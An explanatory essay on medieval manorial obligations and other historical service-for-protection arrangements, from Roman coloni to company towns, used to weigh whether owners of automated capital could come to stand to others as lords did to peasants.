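# Feudal-style labour after automation: historical precedents and whether they could recur

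## What lords and peasants owed each other on a medieval manor

Feudal-style labour is work or service that people give to a powerful person in return for protection and a livelihood. The best-known case comes from medieval Europe, where peasants held land from a lord, spent part of the week working for him without pay, and answered to his court. Some writers expect a version of it to return. They argue that if automated capital, meaning machines that produce with little human help, comes to do most work, its owners could stand to everyone else roughly as lords stood to peasants. To judge whether those owners could one day give protection in exchange for labour, we first need to know what lords and peasants exchanged. English surveyors of the thirteenth and early fourteenth centuries recorded this in detail, sometimes down to the number of eggs a peasant owed.

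### The manor

A manor was an estate under a single lord, whose peasants owed labour and dues for the land they held. Historians call this relationship manorialism. In *Medieval Manorialism and Peasant Serfdom*, the economic historian John Munro (2013) describes it as a lordship based on dependent farming, in which peasants received holdings, worked partly for the lord's benefit, and in return had, "at least in theory", economic and military security. The lord could be a knight, an abbot, an abbess or a bishop.

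Alwalton, a village on the River Nene in Huntingdonshire, belonged to the abbot of Peterborough. A royal inquiry of 1279 covers about 725 acres of the village's ploughland (Medieval Sourcebook translation, *Alwalton Manor, 1279*). The abbot kept some 200 acres as his demesne, the land a lord farmed for himself, along with meadow, a fish pond, a ferry and three water mills. Twenty-three villeins, two or three of them women, held a little over 500 acres between them. Another thirty or so households had only a cottage and a garden plot, often an eighth of an acre, for which they paid a few pence and worked about four days a year.

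A villein was an English serf, a peasant who owed a lord labour and dues and could not lawfully leave without the lord's consent. Some tenants were not villeins. Thomas le Boteler, for example, had a house and three acres at Alwalton by written charter, paid 14 shillings a year and owed no work. According to *Manorial Officeholding and Unfreedom*, serfs made up about half of English tenants before the Black Death of 1348–49, and often more than half on the estates of great landlords.

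Labour services were days of unpaid work that peasants owed on the lord's own land, the demesne. Week-work was a set number of days every week. A villein knew the number but often not the task, which the lord's officers chose. Boon-work was extra labour at ploughing and harvest, when villagers also wanted to work their own fields. It was nominally a request, and the lord usually fed those who came. Some estates distinguished "dry" requests from requests with beer.

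A villein also paid merchet when his daughter married. Munro explains it as originally a charge on marriages outside the estate, which deprived the lord of future workers. When a villein died, the lord took heriot, usually the best animal. In *Feudalism* (1924), Vinogradoff traces heriot to an older custom by which a dead man's family returned the equipment his lord had issued to him. The heir then paid an entry fine to take over the holding. Most lords could also demand tallage, a tax on their unfree tenants.

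### One household in 1279

Hugh Miller was one of Alwalton's eighteen full villeins. He held a virgate, a standard peasant holding, which was 25 acres at Alwalton. In return he owed the abbot three days of work a week all year, except for a week each at Christmas, Easter and Whitsun, for a total of 147 days. He had to supply one man on each of those days and two in autumn, so the duty fell on his household more than on him personally. If the harvest season lasted eight weeks, the second man added 24 days, bringing the household's total to about 170 days a year.

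He also paid 3 shillings and a penny (37 pence), a bushel of wheat, 18 sheaves of oats, three hens, a cock and, at Easter, five eggs. He had to cart goods for the abbot, but only to Peterborough and one other named place. If he sold a brood mare from his yard for ten shillings or more, he owed the abbot fourpence. He also owed merchet and heriot, and each Michaelmas, at the end of September, he paid tallage "at the will of the said abbot".

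Hugh's share of the tallage can only be estimated. The Victoria County History's *Parishes* (1936) puts the total for all Alwalton's villeins and cottagers at £7 a year around 1278. If the villeins alone had paid it, in proportion to their land, Hugh would have owed 6 shillings and 10 pence. The cottagers paid something, so his real share was probably lower, but it very likely still exceeded his money rent.

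In return, Hugh Miller had land. We can roughly estimate its value from the survey, because a tenant of the same name, presumably the same man, rented three more acres for 42 pence, or 14 pence an acre, with no labour attached. His 25 villein acres cost him about one and a half pence an acre in cash, and the abbot took the rest of his return in work, crops and tallage. The entry lists no duties for the abbot, such as defending Hugh or feeding him after a bad harvest. This is only weak evidence that Hugh had no such help, since the surveyors were there to record what tenants owed. But it does mean that historians have to infer most of what they say about the lord's protection, whereas they have a count of the days of labour owed.

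The lord's obligations are easier to see on a manor of Battle Abbey in 1307, where the clerks set the value of each service against the cost of the workers' food. John of Cayworth held a house and 30 acres. He owed two days' harrowing with his own horse, worth fourpence, and the abbey had to give him three meals on each day. Macmillan's *Life on a Medieval Manor* reproduces the entry, which puts the meals at fivepence, so the abbey lost a penny and the clerk recorded the service as worthless. The fuller list in *Duties of a villein* includes fewer than twenty days a year of mowing, carting and cutting heath. After deducting meals, the clerk valued all the services at 2 shillings and threepence-halfpenny, almost exactly what John paid in rent and poultry. Cutting heath, like harrowing, was worth nothing net. A lord could evidently hold a claim to labour worth no more than the meals he owed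 for it, though the clerk did not record whether the abbey still called for such labour.

Villeins had no standard set of obligations. Hugh and John had holdings of similar size but very different burdens, and obligations on other manors differed again. At Willingham in Cambridgeshire in 1251, according to Old Willingham's *Ely Coucher Manor House 1251*, Thomas Wecheharm owed two "works" a week for only 15 acres, and ploughing half an acre counted as one work.

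### The lord's court and the village's custom

Hugh's landlord was also, for most purposes, his judge. Munro stresses that the holder of a manor, knight or not, almost always had the power to hold a court, levy fines and punish, backed by force. English royal courts dealt with serious crime but would not hear a villein's claim to his land against his lord. Most manorial business was routine. At Brightwaltham in 1293, in the roll that Fordham University prints as *The Abbot of Battle's Court at Brithwaltham*, one man owed twelve pence for wrongly blocking what was probably a watercourse, and a woman was in trouble for felling trees against orders. Courts were also a source of income. The one at Borley in Essex met every three weeks and, with its associated rights, was worth 20 shillings a year to the lord, according to a fourteenth-century survey on the Foxearth and District Local History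 Society's site.

Custom, the body of local rules recorded in manorial courts, limited the lord's power. In law a villein held his land at the lord's pleasure, but Vinogradoff writes that in practice custom protected him and his children normally inherited. Lawyers also held that a lord could levy tallage, a tax on his villeins, whenever he liked and as heavily as he liked, and many historians accepted this. Mark Bailey, in *Tallage-at-Will in Later Medieval England*, found from manorial accounts that by about 1300 the date and amount were largely fixed, and that many small manors did not levy it at all. He still thinks villeins found it irksome and a stigma. Because their dues were fixed, some villeins may have paid less than their free neighbours where land was short and market rents were rising.

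Custom constrained lords partly because they ran their manors through villagers. *Manorial Officeholding and Unfreedom* describes how local men collected the rents, organised the labour services and reported who owed what, while their neighbours pressed them to overlook things. Serfs were legally barred from leaving, but the bar was weaker in practice because a manor court had no obvious way to bring back a serf who had gone to live elsewhere.

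Custom could also shift, and not always in the peasants' favour. The Victoria County History records that in a survey of 1125–28, Alwalton's villeins ploughed for the abbot once a week and did other customary service. By 1279 they owed three days' work a week. The surveyors may have counted different things, so this only hints at a heavier burden. Historians also disagree about whether peasants first accepted such terms in exchange for security or had them imposed, and about why the system later declined.

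### Feudalism, narrow and broad

The obligations described so far belong to manorialism. Feudalism in the narrow sense was the tie between a lord and a vassal, a free man who held land from him in return for military service. The vassal knelt, put his folded hands into the lord's hand and swore to be faithful. He then received his land, the fief, through a token such as a flag or a staff, and usually owed about forty days a year of service in arms. Vinogradoff emphasises that the duties ran both ways. Unlike Hugh Miller, a vassal whose lord failed him could leave, and under French doctrine could renounce the lord and keep the land, although trying to do so led more often to war than to a lawsuit.

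The tie between lord and vassal was connected to the tie between lord and peasant, because a fief was usually one or more manors, and the peasants' unpaid work kept the knight in horses and armour. They were still separate institutions. Munro points out that manorialism existed before the lord-and-vassal tie and long outlived it.

Standard definitions of feudalism differ on whether they include peasants. *The Tyranny of a Construct* (Brown 1974) compares the two most influential. The Belgian historian François Ganshof preferred "the narrow, technical, legal sense of the word". He defined feudalism as a set of institutions under which a free man, the vassal, owed obedience and mainly military service to another free man, the lord, who owed him protection and maintenance, usually by granting a fief. His definition leaves out peasants, and he denied that a vassal had to hold powers of justice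 over his land. The French historian Marc Bloch used the word for a whole society. Its features included a subject peasantry, fiefs in place of salaries, the supremacy of specialised warriors, ties of obedience and protection between men, and the break-up of public authority, though family and state survived.

A future in which ordinary people served the owners of machines would be feudal under Ganshof's definition only if they served as free fighting men. It might be feudal under Bloch's, but his definition requires much more than unequal wealth.

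### Why Brown and Reynolds wanted to drop the word

Elizabeth Brown objected to the term "feudalism" partly because it had so many definitions, but also because historians who used it began to treat it as a thing that spread, took root and died. She argued that they ranked countries by how feudal each had become, credited rulers such as William the Conqueror with trying to build a system that only later scholars had imagined, and passed over evidence that did not fit. Her best example is Georges Duby's study of the Mâconnais, a district of eastern France on the edge of feudalism's supposed heartland. Duby found that in the eleventh century, homage between great men there was little more than a promise not to harm each other, military service counted for little, and there was no pyramid of vassals.

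Defenders of the word replied that historians cannot think without general terms, and that "feudalism" is no worse than "war" or "agriculture". Brown answered that those words refer to what many similar things have in common, so people can settle disputes about them by being more precise, but that precision can't settle disputes about "feudalism" because each writer uses it for whichever features of a complicated society they think essential. This seems right about feudalism as the name of an age or a system, but it is a weaker objection to a claim that one particular kind of tie existed.

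Susan Reynolds's *The Middle Ages without Feudalism* continues the argument of her *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994) that historians after the Middle Ages built the usual ideas of the fief and vassalage from the writings of academic lawyers and from epics and romances. Brown had already noted that early British writers on feudalism relied on sixteenth-century editions of one twelfth-century Lombard law book. If both are right, the tidy pyramid of king, lords and vassals comes more from scholarship than from how landholders lived.

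Historians' criticism of the idea of feudalism applies much less to peasants than to vassals. In *The History of the Idea of Lehnswesen* (the German word for the system of fiefs), Reynolds (2017) exempted the Marxist idea of feudalism, which centres on the conflict between landlords and peasants, as "relatively simple and well attested". Brown wanted to keep "feudal" for matters to do with fiefs, and urged historians to study the actual ties between people, including ties of dependence that involved service or protection. Hugh Miller's obligation to work three days a week can be described without any theory of feudalism.

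### Four features

The useful comparison, then, is with a kind of tie and not with an age. A feudal-style arrangement, in the sense that matters for the future of labour, has four features:

- People give labour or service.
- The lord gives them protection and a living.
- The tie is personal and hard to leave.
- The lord holds powers of justice or force.

The manor fits, though imperfectly. Hugh gave labour, got his living from the abbot's land and was subject to the abbot's court. The evidence for protection is the weakest, and his tie to the abbot was only loosely personal, since he belonged to the abbey's estate whoever was abbot. A vassal had a more personal tie to his lord and a more explicit promise of protection, but he also had better ways to leave.

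Much of what people now call feudal is very unequal but involves no exchange of service for protection. For example, an owner might collect rent from millions of people who never work for him, or might live behind walls and have no dealings with anyone outside.

Two further terms describe conditions that could affect whether such a tie returns. Automated capital means machines and software that produce goods, services or defence with little or no human labour. Full automation is a hypothetical state in which machines can do every human task at least as well as people can.

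## Other times when people gave service for protection

Alwalton's villeins inherited their obligations, so the 1279 survey is little help in explaining why people first accepted a lord. Five other cases, from fifth-century Gaul to the American coalfields, are more useful for this question. In most of them we can see what people feared, what they handed over and how easily they could leave.

### Roman farmers and the tax collector

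Salvian, a priest in Marseille, wrote *On the Government of God* (translated 1930) in the 440s to explain why God was letting barbarian armies take Rome's western provinces. He blamed the Romans' sins and counted the way they taxed each other among the worst. He describes leading townsmen who approved new levies, for instance to honour visiting envoys, and left smallholders to pay them. When the government granted tax relief, the rich shared it among themselves.

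Some smallholders who could not pay their taxes fled to the Goths, and others joined the Bagaudae, bands of rebels in Gaul and Spain. Salvian wondered why all the poor did not leave, and concluded that they could not take their fields, houses and households with them. Many of those who stayed put themselves under the protection of a powerful neighbour, signing over most of their property before he did anything for them. This kept the father safe for his lifetime but left his sons with no inheritance. Some families went on paying tax on farms they had lost, because the assessment stayed in their name.

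Other smallholders abandoned their farms and moved to the estates of the rich as coloni, tenant farmers whom Roman law tied to the estate. Salvian writes that they arrived as outsiders and that the owners soon began to treat these free-born people as property.

Salvian was preaching, and he had good reason to exaggerate the wrongs of the rich. Imperial laws partly support his account. In 395 the emperors complained that many people "hide under the shadow of the powerful" to avoid what they owed, and other laws set heavy fines for patronage. But the legal historian Boudewijn Sirks (2024), in *The Colonate in the West, 438–ca. 506*, notes that the section on patronage in the Theodosian Code, the imperial law collection of 438, deals only with Egypt, and that the western provinces do not seem to have needed such legislation. The bargains Salvian describes were probably real, but they may have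 been less common in Gaul than he implies. Sirks also finds that tenants used patrons against their own landlords. Whole hamlets of coloni offered themselves to an outside protector and then, it seems, neglected their landlord's work.

What the smallholders gave was mainly property. Salvian does not mention days of work until they have lost their farms and become tenants.

### The tied tenant

The emperors had their own reason for keeping tenants in place, because a landowner answered for the taxes of the coloni registered on his estate, and a tenant who left took part of the tax base with him. The oldest surviving law on the subject dates from 332, but Sirks thinks the arrangement is older. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The colonate in the Roman Empire* (2025) summarises his hypothesis that it grew out of a private contract, used in Egypt from the first century, by which a person surrendered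 himself to someone who paid his debts, including his taxes. In his view, the emperor Diocletian's government brought this relationship under public law around 300 by entering it in an official register.

A law of 393 bound tenants in Thrace, in the eastern Balkans, to the land (Gebara da Silva, 2021, *Duties and Rights of Landowners and Tenants in a Late Roman Law*). The emperors had just abolished the poll tax there, and tenants might have concluded that they could now go where they liked. The emperors ordered that tenants, although free-born, should count as "slaves of the land" on which they were born, and that the landowner should have "the solicitude of a patron and the power of an owner". Anyone who took in another landowner's tenant had to pay two pounds of gold and send the man back with his family and belongings.

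Gebara da Silva notes that this made little legal sense, since slaves could not have patrons in Roman law. He adds that the law also restrained landowners, who could no longer recruit each other's tenants. In *The Colonate in the Year 438 in Theodosius' Code*, Sirks (2024) dates the Thracian rule to 398 and thinks the emperors feared losing labour in provinces that war had already damaged. He also notes that these tenants, unlike some medieval serfs, did not answer to their landlord's court or need his permission to marry. Hugh Miller had both burdens, so he was less free than these tenants in those respects.

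It is unclear how the arrangement ended. An eighth-century Byzantine farming code does not mention coloni, though a later legal treatise does. The word survived in the west, where a survey from the 820s, translated in the Ames Foundation's *Documents of Continental Feudalism*, lists many coloni on the lands of the abbey of Saint-Germain near Paris. Some small tenants there owed a day's work a week, a hen and five eggs. These dues look very like those at Alwalton, but the shared name does not prove that the earlier institution grew into the later one, and Sirks knows of no link between the tied tenants of the east and the serfs of medieval western Europe.

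### A hungry man's contract

Frankish scribes kept collections of model documents with blanks for the names. The collection from Tours, from the first half of the eighth century, includes one for a free man who cannot support himself. It records a commendation, the act by which a free person put himself under a powerful man's protection in return for service.

The man first explains that he has nothing to feed or clothe himself with. He then says that he came to the lord and asked for his protection. So, at least on paper, he initiated the arrangement.

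The lord must provide food and clothing, but only "as far as I shall merit by my services". There is no minimum, so a man who fell ill would have had to rely on the lord's goodwill or a generous reading of the clause.

In return, the man promises services "becoming to a freeman" for as long as he lives. That condition protected his legal status and presumably let him refuse work that people thought fit only for slaves. It did not limit the amount of work, so he knew much less precisely what he owed than Hugh Miller did with his 147 days.

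The man then gives up any right to leave the lord's "power and protection" for the rest of his life. If either side tries to break the agreement, that side pays a sum that the scribe filled in, but the agreement still holds, so neither can pay to get out of it. Both parties sign two copies.

The contract gives the lord one man's service for life in return for his keep. It does not involve land or weapons, bind the man's children, or give the lord the right to hold a court.

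In *The Fief*, a chapter of *Feudal Society*, the historian Marc Bloch writes that most people who commended themselves to a lord in the Frankish period wanted support as well as protection, often because they were hungry. He traces the same plea back to St Augustine, who described poor people looking for a patron who would feed them. Lords often wanted property as well as followers.

Historians do not know how many people signed such contracts. Sirks, in *Dependencies in the Formulae in the Frankish Kingdom*, argues that the model documents were used in practice, because one person's subjection to another was not valid without a document. However, historians cannot show that any surviving deed follows one of the models. Rio (2008), in *High and Low*, disputes the assumption that great men entered such ties freely while poor men were simply forced into them. The deals in the model documents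 vary, and some people of modest rank could negotiate. In 816 a man called Cozbert gave the monastery of St Gall a detailed list of what he expected it to provide each year, including shoes and clothing.

Kings soon limited when a man could leave his lord. Under one rule from the early ninth century, a man who had accepted goods worth as little as one solidus (a coin) from his lord could not leave unless the lord tried to kill him, beat him with a club, violate his wife or daughter, or take his inheritance. In 816 the emperor Louis the Pious listed five grounds on which a vassal could leave. One was that the lord could have defended him but had not, so a lord who neglected this duty could lose his vassal. In 847 Louis's sons declared that every free man should choose a lord, which may have been either a permission or a command. They also forbade anyone to take in a man who had left his lord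 without just cause. Roman emperors had made much the same rule for tenants in Thrace.

Commendation had no clear end. Vinogradoff explains that useful armed followers came to expect a permanent income, which only land could provide. Among fighting men, personal service therefore developed into the fief. A man who offered only his labour had less to bargain with, and he or his children probably became ordinary dependants of an estate.

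### Japanese landholders and their patrons

People with land also commended themselves. Vinogradoff retells a Flemish chronicler's story about two brothers, Herred and Hacket, who owned large estates outright in the early eleventh century. Two neighbouring counts harassed them, each wanting to become their lord. Herred gave his land to a bishop and received it back as a hereditary fief. Hacket made the same arrangement with the count of Boulogne, one of the two who had harassed him.

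In Japan this kind of bargain became a large part of the landholding system. From about the eighth century, nobles, temples and shrines held private estates called shōen, and the best-connected owners obtained exemptions from tax. A local landholder who could not get an exemption could commend his land to someone who could. *The Estate System* describes how both then took a share of the income. The original holder sometimes went on managing the land. The Shimazu estate in southern Kyushu became the largest shōen. According to one medieval account, it began as wasteland that its developer opened up in the 1020s and gave to the regent, Fujiwara no Yorimichi, to escape the provincial government.

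According to Adolphson and Ramseyer, temples offered tax exemption, settled property disputes within their estates, and defended the estates against outsiders. Artisans and merchants could buy similar protection by joining a temple-sponsored guild, and the temple would enforce their contracts. By the twelfth century, some patrons had such complete immunity that provincial officials could not enter their estates even to pursue a criminal. Frankish kings had given churches a similar privilege, and the Ames Foundation's collection includes a model grant that bars royal officials from church land and lets the church keep the taxes. By giving away these powers, rulers in both countries increased the protection that private lords could offer.

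In Japan, a local magnate usually made the bargain. He gave up part of his income and title but did not work for his patron. The cultivators on his land paid part of their crop to support both men, and nothing suggests that anyone asked for their consent. The magnate could choose his patron at the start, but he would presumably have lost the exemption if he left later.

The patrons' power rested on rank and influence at court, and they lost it when armed men stopped respecting either. Between the mid-fourteenth and late sixteenth centuries, warriors took over the estates and their income, and villages came to owe loyalty to regional warlords, the daimyō.

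### English retainers

In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, English lords paid retainers for personal, household or armed service. The more important retainers had a written contract called an indenture. A knight might promise to serve for life in peace and war and to bring a set number of men when his lord called. In return, the lord promised him wages on campaign and an annual fee, often about 20 marks (£13 6s 8d), from the rents of a named manor. Historians call the system "bastard feudalism", a label from the 1880s that reflects an older view of it as a corruption of true feudalism.

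Retainers were mostly gentlemen with land of their own, so they did not depend on the fee for a living. They feared that a neighbour with a powerful friend would win a lawsuit by pressuring the jury, or would seize a disputed manor. They wanted "good lordship", meaning the lord's backing in such quarrels. William, Lord Hastings, who was Edward IV's chamberlain, retained dozens of men in the 1460s and 1470s and promised most of them good lordship but no fee. The contracts were for life, but men took fees from several lords and drifted away from a lord who had lost the king's favour.

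The system also worsened the disorder that led people to seek a lord's protection. If one party to a dispute had a lord's support, the other needed it too. The Commons in Parliament complained repeatedly about bands of men wearing a lord's badge who intimidated the courts. In 1390 Richard II restricted the right to give out livery, the lord's uniform or badge. A statute of 1468 forbade lords to retain anyone except household servants, officials and lawyers, with a penalty of £5 a month for each man, and Henry VII's Parliament tightened the law in 1504. In 1507 the Crown prosecuted Lord Bergavenny for unlawfully retaining 471 men over thirty months. Under the 1468 penalty he owed £70,650, far more than he could pay, and he settled for much less.

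Kings relied on lords' retinues to raise armies, and they licensed lords they trusted to keep retainers or overlooked it when they did. The laws probably worked more by making retainers a risk for any lord the king distrusted than by abolishing them. Adam Smith separately argued that retainers declined because lords found other things to spend their money on.

### The company town

An American coal miner around 1910 might work for, rent from and shop with the same company. Companies built towns next to remote mines and mills because there was often no other housing. Many paid workers partly in scrip (tokens or paper notes that only the company store accepted at full value). In return for labour, the worker got a wage, a house, credit at the store and sometimes a doctor.

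No law stopped him from leaving, but his lease usually ended with his job, so dismissal also meant eviction. Companies could also use force. From the 1860s until the 1930s, Pennsylvania allowed railway, coal and iron companies to employ private police with the powers of public officers. In West Virginia, companies hired detective agencies. In May 1920, agents from one of them came to Matewan to evict the families of miners who had joined a union, and ten people were killed in the gunfight that followed.

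The economist Price Fishback, who studied early twentieth-century coalfields, thinks the popular picture of miners trapped by debt to the company store is exaggerated. Miners moved between camps often, and a company that charged too much for food or rent had to pay higher wages to attract them. His argument is strong for the terms companies offered in ordinary years, but it applies less to strikes, when a company could evict families just when they had no wages.

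Pullman, the best-known company town, was milder in most respects. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built it south of Chicago in the early 1880s, with brick houses, parks and a library. He did not pay in scrip, and the shops were independent businesses that rented their premises from him. But the company owned every house and could evict tenants on ten days' notice under its leases. In an 1885 study, the economist Richard Ely called the town "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism".

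After the financial panic of 1893 the company cut wages by about a quarter on average but left rents unchanged. A federal commission later found that those rents were 20 to 25 per cent higher than for comparable homes nearby. The company's wage bill fell from about $7.2 million in the year to July 1893 to about $4.5 million in the year to July 1894, while its dividends rose from $2.52 million to $2.88 million. Layoffs and the strike that began in May 1894 account for part of the fall in the wage bill. By the start of the strike, tenants owed the company about $70,000 in rent.

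Railway workers across the country supported the strikers by refusing to handle trains with Pullman cars. A federal court ordered them to end the boycott, President Cleveland sent troops to Chicago, and the strike collapsed in July. The company then took back only workers who gave up their union membership. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the company's charter did not allow it to own a town, and ordered it to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing. Company towns elsewhere declined more slowly, as cars let workers live further from the mine and federal law strengthened unions in the 1930s.

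### Who sought a lord and who was bound

The table scores each case on the four features of a feudal-style arrangement. Salvian's smallholders and the tied tenants have separate rows because their positions were so different.

| Case | Gives labour or service | Gets protection and a living | Personal tie, hard to leave | Lord holds justice or force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman smallholder and patron | Little; mainly land | Protection only | Yes | Informally |
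| Tied Roman tenant | Yes | Yes, at least in law | Hard to leave, but tied to an estate | Partly |
| Frankish commendation | Yes | Yes, if he earns it | Yes | Not in the contract |
| Japanese landholder and patron | No; a share of income | Protection only | Partly | Yes |
| English retainer | Yes, often armed | Protection, usually a fee | Loosely | Through influence and armed men |
| Company town | Yes | A living; little protection | Hard to leave, rarely personal | Yes in some coalfields |

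The commended Frank comes closest to a full match, and he had the least to offer. People in a stronger position brought a lord more than their labour. In Gaul, Flanders and Japan they brought land, and in England they brought armed followers and local standing. They all wanted a lord because the public authorities taxed unfairly, could not keep order or could not give them a fair hearing. They could choose their lord, at least at the start.

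By contrast, the tied tenant and the company-town worker were already dependent when someone made it harder for them to leave, and neither had sought protection. The Thracian tenant was working another man's land when the emperors forbade him to move, much as later rulers did to peasants in Russia and eastern Europe. The miner's home came with his job, so leaving the job meant losing the home.

One kind of dependence could also lead to the other. Salvian's smallholders went to a patron by choice, and the bargain could be reasonable for them. Their sons had little choice but to become someone's tenants, because they had no farm to inherit and could be left with nothing to bargain with.

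Dependants seldom ended these arrangements. Warriors took the Japanese patrons' estates, and the Crown took away English lords' freedom to retain men. The workers at Pullman did try, but their strike failed, and four years later a court ordered the company to sell the town.

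## The case that owners of machines could become lords

In Gaul and in the Frankish kingdom, people went to a lord when they could not feed themselves or when the public authorities had failed them. Some writers think automation could bring both conditions back, and for far more people at once. The full argument has five steps, from the loss of wages to a bond of service, and each depends on an assumption that could be false. Writers who describe the future as "feudal" mostly defend only two or three of these steps.

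### From a lost wage to a lord

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $25 an hour, the market wage that competing employers would pay her. This is roughly the value that one more bookkeeper adds. If software can do the same work for $2 an hour, employers have no reason to pay her much more than that. In earlier waves of automation she could have moved to a job that machines did badly. Under full automation she would compete with inexpensive machines in every job, and her wage could fall below the price of food and rent.

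This case assumes that machines can replace people in nearly every job, including jobs that do not exist yet, and that wages fall faster than prices. Prices matter because the same machines would make many goods cheaper. Land is an exception, so housing might be the first thing people could not afford. Economists disagree about how far wages would fall under full automation, and some expect much milder effects in the near future. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that data centres, which employ very few people, are drawing investment away from projects that would have employed more. He expects wages to grow more slowly, and possibly fall, but doubts that mass unemployment will follow.

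Low wages would matter less to people who owned some of the machines, but most people own almost nothing that pays them an income. Milanović's *New capitalism III* (2025) puts the share of people in rich countries who are "capital destitute" at between one-half and almost 90 per cent, even after counting pension savings. In India it is 97 per cent. In China, about half the population receives some income from capital, a larger share than in the United States or Britain. The argument therefore holds only if ownership of AI is at least about as concentrated as ownership of other capital is now. It would fail if a public fund held shares in AI companies for every citizen.

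A lord needs armed force as well as wealth. A medieval lord could keep his estates only if armed men would fight for them, and he had to feed those men, reward them and hold their loyalty. If drones and other automated weapons can guard an estate, an owner could defend himself without such men and extend the same defence to anyone he chose. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2014 that drones could in this way end the military importance of ordinary people. Owners could gain this power only if they were able to get such weapons and the state was unable or unwilling to stop them. They would not have to defy the state openly, because a government that depended on a few AI companies might grant them police powers, as Pennsylvania did for its coal companies.

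People without wages or property could still live on public support, as many pensioners do. Those who expect that support to shrink usually argue that governments would lose their incentive to provide it. Since the industrial revolution, governments have gained from healthy, educated populations, who produce more and pay more tax. They have also had to listen to their people, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders. Once machines do the work and the fighting, a government loses much less by neglecting its people. Writers who make this argument often compare the result to a rentier state, which is funded by income from resources it controls, such as oil, rather than by taxes on its people's work.

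Not every such state neglects its citizens. Norway has large oil revenues and generous public services, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil. So the argument requires more than a change in incentives. The elections, courts and political habits that developed while governments needed their people would also have to fail once that need ended. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats something like this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions.

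By this stage the bookkeeper has no adequate wage, no property and no public support. Her outside option, the best she could get by refusing an offer, is so poor that she would accept almost any terms that included housing, food and safety. It is less clear why anyone would make her an offer if machines work better than she does, and some forecasters think owners would shut the poor out. The best answer is that keeping her would cost an owner almost nothing. Someone with an income of a billion dollars a year could support a thousand people at $20,000 each for 2 per cent of it, so even a mild wish for human attendants, an audience or political supporters might be reason enough.

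That explains why an owner might pay for human service, but not why he would want dependants. If wages are very low, he can hire a gardener by the hour, so he has no obvious reason to bind one to him and have to feed him in old age. The argument assumes that he would prefer the lasting tie, perhaps because he values loyalty or enjoys having people under him.

A tie of this kind might begin as a fairly free bargain, with several owners competing for the most useful or agreeable people. It would become less free if leaving became worse than staying. That could happen without any law, as it did for miners who would lose their houses if they quit. It would happen faster if owners agreed not to take in each other's people, as Roman emperors ordered in Thrace and Frankish kings did in 847. The next generation would start with no property and nothing to bargain with, like the sons of Salvian's smallholders.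 Running away was the serf's best remedy, but an owner with access to cameras and payment records could probably find a runaway quickly.

All this assumes that people have nowhere better to go. If one rich country admitted everyone, or a few owners were generous, owners elsewhere would have to offer mild terms too.

All five steps have to hold, so the full sequence is much less likely than any single step. For illustration, someone who thought each step 70 per cent likely, given the steps before it, would put the full sequence at about 17 per cent (0.7 to the fifth power). At 50 per cent for each step, it would be about 3 per cent. It is therefore possible to find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. The beginning and end of the argument are also in tension, because the better machines are at everything, the more likely wages are to collapse, but the less reason an owner has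 to want anyone's service.

### A closed upper class

Many comparisons between an automated future and feudalism concern rank. One common argument is that AI would freeze the social order. At present, people without money can rise because talent is scarce and money does not reliably buy it. In 1903, Samuel Langley had government funding for his flying machine but lost to the Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop. If an AI system can match the most talented person, and anyone who pays can run as many copies as they like, the rich no longer have to find talented people or win them over. The talented poor then lose their main way up, and whoever owned capital at the time keeps their lead and passes it on. Some who argue this way compare the result to aristocratic families whose standing went back to an ancestor's part in a battle, except that a future family's standing might go back to a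 relative who worked at an AI company at the right moment.

This argument covers the loss of wages, the concentration of ownership and often the weakening of governments' incentives, but it does not include a bond of service. The people at the bottom could live comfortably on a public income and never meet or work for an owner. Some versions stress a contrast with feudalism, because lords lived off their peasants' work and so had a reason to keep them alive, which owners of machines would lack.

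Milanović (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, an essay written with the historian Nils Gilman, draws a similar picture from income data. He calls people who are rich in both wages and capital "homoploutic". About 3 per cent of Americans fit this description, being in the top tenth by earnings, by income from capital and by total income. In Mexico, where the rich mostly do not work for a wage, the figure is below 1 per cent. The American group is fairly new. Berman and Milanović (2023), in *Homoploutia*, found that in 1950 only 10 per cent of the top tenth of American capital earners were also in the top tenth by earnings from work. The figure is now 30 per cent.

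These people receive about $20,500 a year per person from capital alone, or more than $80,000 for a family of four, according to *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), the essay's Italian version. Most could therefore lose their salaries without needing a protector. By contrast, 60 per cent of American households have negligible income from capital. Milanović and Gilman call this distribution almost feudal, meaning that it is extremely unequal.

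Milanović and Gilman see two possible futures for the group, depending on whether AI complements highly paid professional work or replaces it. If AI complements it, the same families collect both high salaries and growing investment income, and they pass on both advantages. The group might grow from about a third of the best-paid tenth to half or two-thirds of it. If AI replaces lawyers, doctors and software engineers, their salaries shrink or vanish and they live on their investments, as rich Mexicans do. In both cases, people without capital lose their way of reaching the top.

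Below this elite they expect a service class of gardeners, home nursing aides, bartenders and mechanics, who do what AI cannot yet do for low to moderate wages. At the bottom is a "redundant population", whose material needs a basic income could in theory meet. They say this pyramid has a "pre-industrial (that is, feudal) shape", sharply graded at the top with no substantial middle. "Feudal" here describes how people are distributed between classes, since a gardener in this society works for a wage and can presumably change employers, and someone on a basic income owes nothing for it. Wages have collapsed only for the redundant, because service workers still earn a living.

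Milanović and Gilman come closer to describing lords and followers when they discuss instability. They write that the late Roman Republic fell because powerful families could not settle their disputes and mobilised the city's idle poor against each other. They think a modern plutocrat might do the same. The plutocrat would probably have to give the redundant something in return for their support. But people who could back a rival the following year would be more like the English retainers who drifted between lords than like Hugh Miller.

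The strength of this case is uncertain. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, a separate essay about a society of four classes, Milanović calls AI's effects "quite difficult or even impossible to predict".

Joel Kotkin, an American writer on cities and class, is more confident. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), he says he thinks the big technology companies have more power than any government except China's. He casts them as barons and compares their dealings with elected leaders to the barons' dealings with King John at Runnymede, where the king had to accept Magna Carta in 1215. He expects the established companies to stay dominant even if the boom in AI shares collapses, because they have other secure income.

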